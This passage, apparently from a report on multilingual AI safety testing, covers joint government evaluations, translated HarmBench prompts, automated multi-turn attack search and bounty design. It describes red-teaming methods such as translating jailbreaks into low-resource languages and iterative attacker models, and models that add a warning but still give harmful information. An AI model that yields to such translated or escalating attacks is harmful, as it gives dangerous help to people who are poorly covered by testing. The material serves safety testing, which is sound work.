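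The best argument for the expense is that local experts can add harms to the list. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and were calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. They had been in clinical use for decades when a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed this. Local experts have blind spots too. Five people can't represent every region and class in Indonesia, and a linguist may know little about what worries a farmer.

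### Joint tests by governments

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI for safety, and some of these institutes test models together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two freely downloadable models, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

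The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Each institute took one to three languages, checked the translations with native speakers and marked the replies. An automatic judge also marked them. Some languages were tested with only part of the set, but a full run in ten languages with two models would produce nearly 14,000 replies.

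The institutes published rates, not failure counts. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and at most about 10 to 15 percentage points worse. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

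The automatic judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Replies on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than any gap between English and another language, so a team that relied on the judge alone could have got the comparison wrong. The team also couldn't have guessed where the judge would do badly from how much text a language has online, since Japanese is a high-resource language, while the disagreement in Swahili was 5% or less.

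The judge and the human marker disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge tended to accept these replies. When asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge considered this reply factual and suitably cautious, while the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

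Local knowledge also changed what counted as a failure. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged replies from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so helping was no longer an offence.

The exercise's main results come from only one run per language, most languages had few markers, and the two models tested can't represent the rest. A later joint test of AI agents that carry out tasks also gave mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that English was marginally safer overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but was no safer, or even less safe, in some scenarios.

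### Inputs made by machines

The easiest way to test a chatbot in a new language is to translate an existing set of prompts. Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B this way in two hours on a laptop. The test used a free translation model to translate 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set in English, into Yoruba and four other languages, and a small guard model to label the replies. Another tester could repeat it in a new language by changing little more than the translation setting.

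Gaikwad dropped the sample's 25 requests about copyright after seeing the replies. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. That part of the test therefore measured capability instead of safety, and keeping it would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English. The table breaks down the results for the other 75 requests. Their 375 translated prompts drew 35 unsafe replies, and the English versions drew none.

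| Type of request | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 (4.4%) |
| Contextual (with background text) | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 (19.2%) |

Two thirds of the unsafe replies came from the smaller, contextual part, so a tester who used only the standard requests would have found a much smaller gap. The 375 prompts are 75 requests, each translated five times. If the same few requests failed in several languages, the results provide less independent evidence than 375 different requests would.

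Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the result. When Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed, no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The test is therefore a good reason to hire a Yoruba speaker. But Gaikwad had no similar check on the guard model's labels, so the test is a poor basis for telling Yoruba speakers how safe the model is.

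Automated search can reach inputs that translation alone misses. One model writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply and revises the prompt until something goes wrong. The model can continue for many messages, which few people have the patience to do in several languages. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a study by Singhania and colleagues in which models were about 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English than at the first message, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the conversation was also in another language. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of rare failures could help testers divide computing time between the models doing the searching.

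Once a tester has listed features such as a language, a missing accent mark and a long conversation, a program can write a message for every pair of features. It can also simulate thousands of users, although they may not behave like real people.

Gaikwad argues that none of these methods can find a type of harm that is missing from the list. An optimiser that searches an English list more thoroughly will find more ways to produce the listed harms, but it won't reveal that the list relies too heavily on English. He compares this to cryptography, where automated code-breaking improved for decades, but it was researchers with other backgrounds who found the attacks that recover a key from the time or electric current a device uses.

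This argument is strongest for programs that work from a fixed list. A tester could also ask a language model to list harms particular to Kenya, and the list might well include the mistaken-payment scam if the model was trained on enough Kenyan news. It is less likely to include a harm that people discuss only in person or in a language the model processes poorly. Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker limited to an English list found local harms as often as local people do.

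### Paying for neglected inputs

A bounty pays people for each failure they find, and a targeted call invites a particular group to test. The organiser of either can offer more for inputs that few others have tried. The organiser also has to decide which groups are under-tested, set the payments, record every attempt, and check that each claimed failure is real and new.

The Singapore challenges used points and prizes in this way, so they offer some evidence on whether incentives change what people try. In 2024, testers got three points for a failure that took one prompt, two points for two prompts and one point for three prompts. The organisers wanted short examples they could reuse in automated tests, and 86.1% of accepted failures took a single prompt. That fits the incentive, but no group of testers worked under different rules, so the first prompt might have worked just as often without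 it.

Bonuses for variety gave teams five extra points for finding failures in four of the five categories of bias, another five for every five failures in one category, and ten for every ten unique failures. The category for biases peculiar to one country received only 198 of the 2,209 flags (9%), although annotators accepted 77% of its flags in regional languages, the highest rate of any category. A team could skip this category and still collect the bonus for covering four. Examples for it may also have been the hardest to think of, but a bonus that required all five categories would have given teams more reason to try.

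In 2026, a task's value fell as more people solved it, which rewarded testers for trying tasks that others hadn't solved. Prizes went to the top three testers in English and to the best tester from each of the 14 countries in that country's regional language, so someone working in Lao competed only with others from Laos. Testers split their effort evenly between English and the regional languages, but the schedule gave the two equal time, so the even split doesn't show that the prizes worked.

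WildChat hints that incentives can change who takes part. Its free access to OpenAI's models was in effect a reward, and it drew many people from places without ChatGPT. But they came to use a chatbot, and a reward for testing one might attract different people.

An organiser could run an experiment to test whether higher rewards lead testers to try an under-tested language more often. It could offer half of a group of bilingual testers the same reward for any failure and the other half double for failures in that language, then compare how many attempts each half made in it. It would have to count all attempts, not just reported failures, because higher pay could also lead people to report weaker examples.

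When a bounty pays only for failures, testers have no reason to report inputs the chatbot handled well, so the organiser gets a list of faults but can't calculate a failure rate or apply the rule of three. People may also run an English jailbreak through translation software to claim the higher rate for Burmese, or submit the same fault in slightly different words. Checking for this takes Burmese speakers, and the rate was higher because they are scarce.

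### Which gaps each method can reach

| Gap in public testing | Reserved tests | Native speakers and experts | Machine-made inputs | Targeted payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | give each a minimum, if someone can write and mark tests | good, but few people are available | cheap, with errors in translation and marking | good if speakers hear of the offer |
| Dialects and irregular writing | only if each is a separate group | good for dialects and mixed languages | good for typing errors, less so for dialects | good for people's everyday writing |
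| Rare subjects and local rules | too many to list | good within each expert's field | easy to write, hard to check | good if they attract people with the right knowledge |
| Unusual combinations | too few tests for each | mostly by chance | good for features someone has listed | mostly by chance |
| Users at greater risk | only if tests specify the user | good with clinicians or others who know them | simulated users only | risky if payment encourages harmful use |

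Machines can produce nearly any input that someone can describe, so they work best for combinations and for languages that translation software handles well. They are weakest where describing the problem or recognising a bad answer takes local knowledge. A team could therefore use a cheap translated test to decide which languages its few native speakers should check. They would also need to check some languages that looked safe, because a model can look safe when it has merely failed to understand the requests, as several models did in Yoruba.

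Of these methods, only payments can reach people the organiser doesn't know how to find. Someone who has lived with a rare disease for 20 years might answer a public call, though no testing company would have thought to hire them. Payment is a bad way to recruit people in distress, because it could reward someone with an eating disorder for asking a chatbot for diet advice.

### Should effort follow the number of people?

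Spending as much on a tiny group as on English can seem wasteful, or even unfair. Suppose one fault spoils 1% of English answers, and another spoils 20% of answers in a group that makes up 0.01% of use. At 18 billion messages a week, half of them in English, the first fault affects 90 million answers and the second affects 360,000. If both faults do the same harm each time and cost the same to find and fix, the English one should come first, because fixing it prevents 250 times as much harm.

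But testers are usually choosing where to run the next 100 tests, and English already has thousands. If a fault occurs in 2% of a group's answers, either 4,900 or 5,000 tests will almost certainly reveal it, so moving 100 tests away from English hardly affects English users. For the smallest group, going from one test to 100 raises the chance of seeing such a fault from 2% to 87%. The argument for putting the largest groups first is much stronger for repairs, because fixing the small group's fault might delay work on the one that affects 90 million answers.

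The harm may also differ between groups. A clumsy sentence in an English email wastes a minute of someone's time, while advice in Hausa to use a toxic local product could kill someone. If the fault in the small group does more than 250 times as much harm each time it occurs, it does more harm in total. Testers can't know how serious a group's failures are until they test it, which is a reason to run some tests on every group and then more on those where the first failures are serious.

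For deliberate misuse, the number of ordinary users matters even less. Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into whichever language works. The risk depends on the language where the chatbot's safeguards are weakest, among those the attacker can use, and an average weighted by ordinary use hides that risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests different levels of testing for different languages, based partly on how many people speak them, with a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends covering a broader range of languages in jailbreak tests, because attackers can use languages that few ordinary users write.

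This reply also has limits. It applies only to requests that are dangerous in anyone's hands, so it gives no reason to check tax advice in every language. An attacker also needs a usable answer, so a language in which the model writes only nonsense poses little danger of this kind until a better model comes out. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so even 100 tests in each would total over 700,000. For most of those languages, a testing team would struggle to find even one qualified marker.
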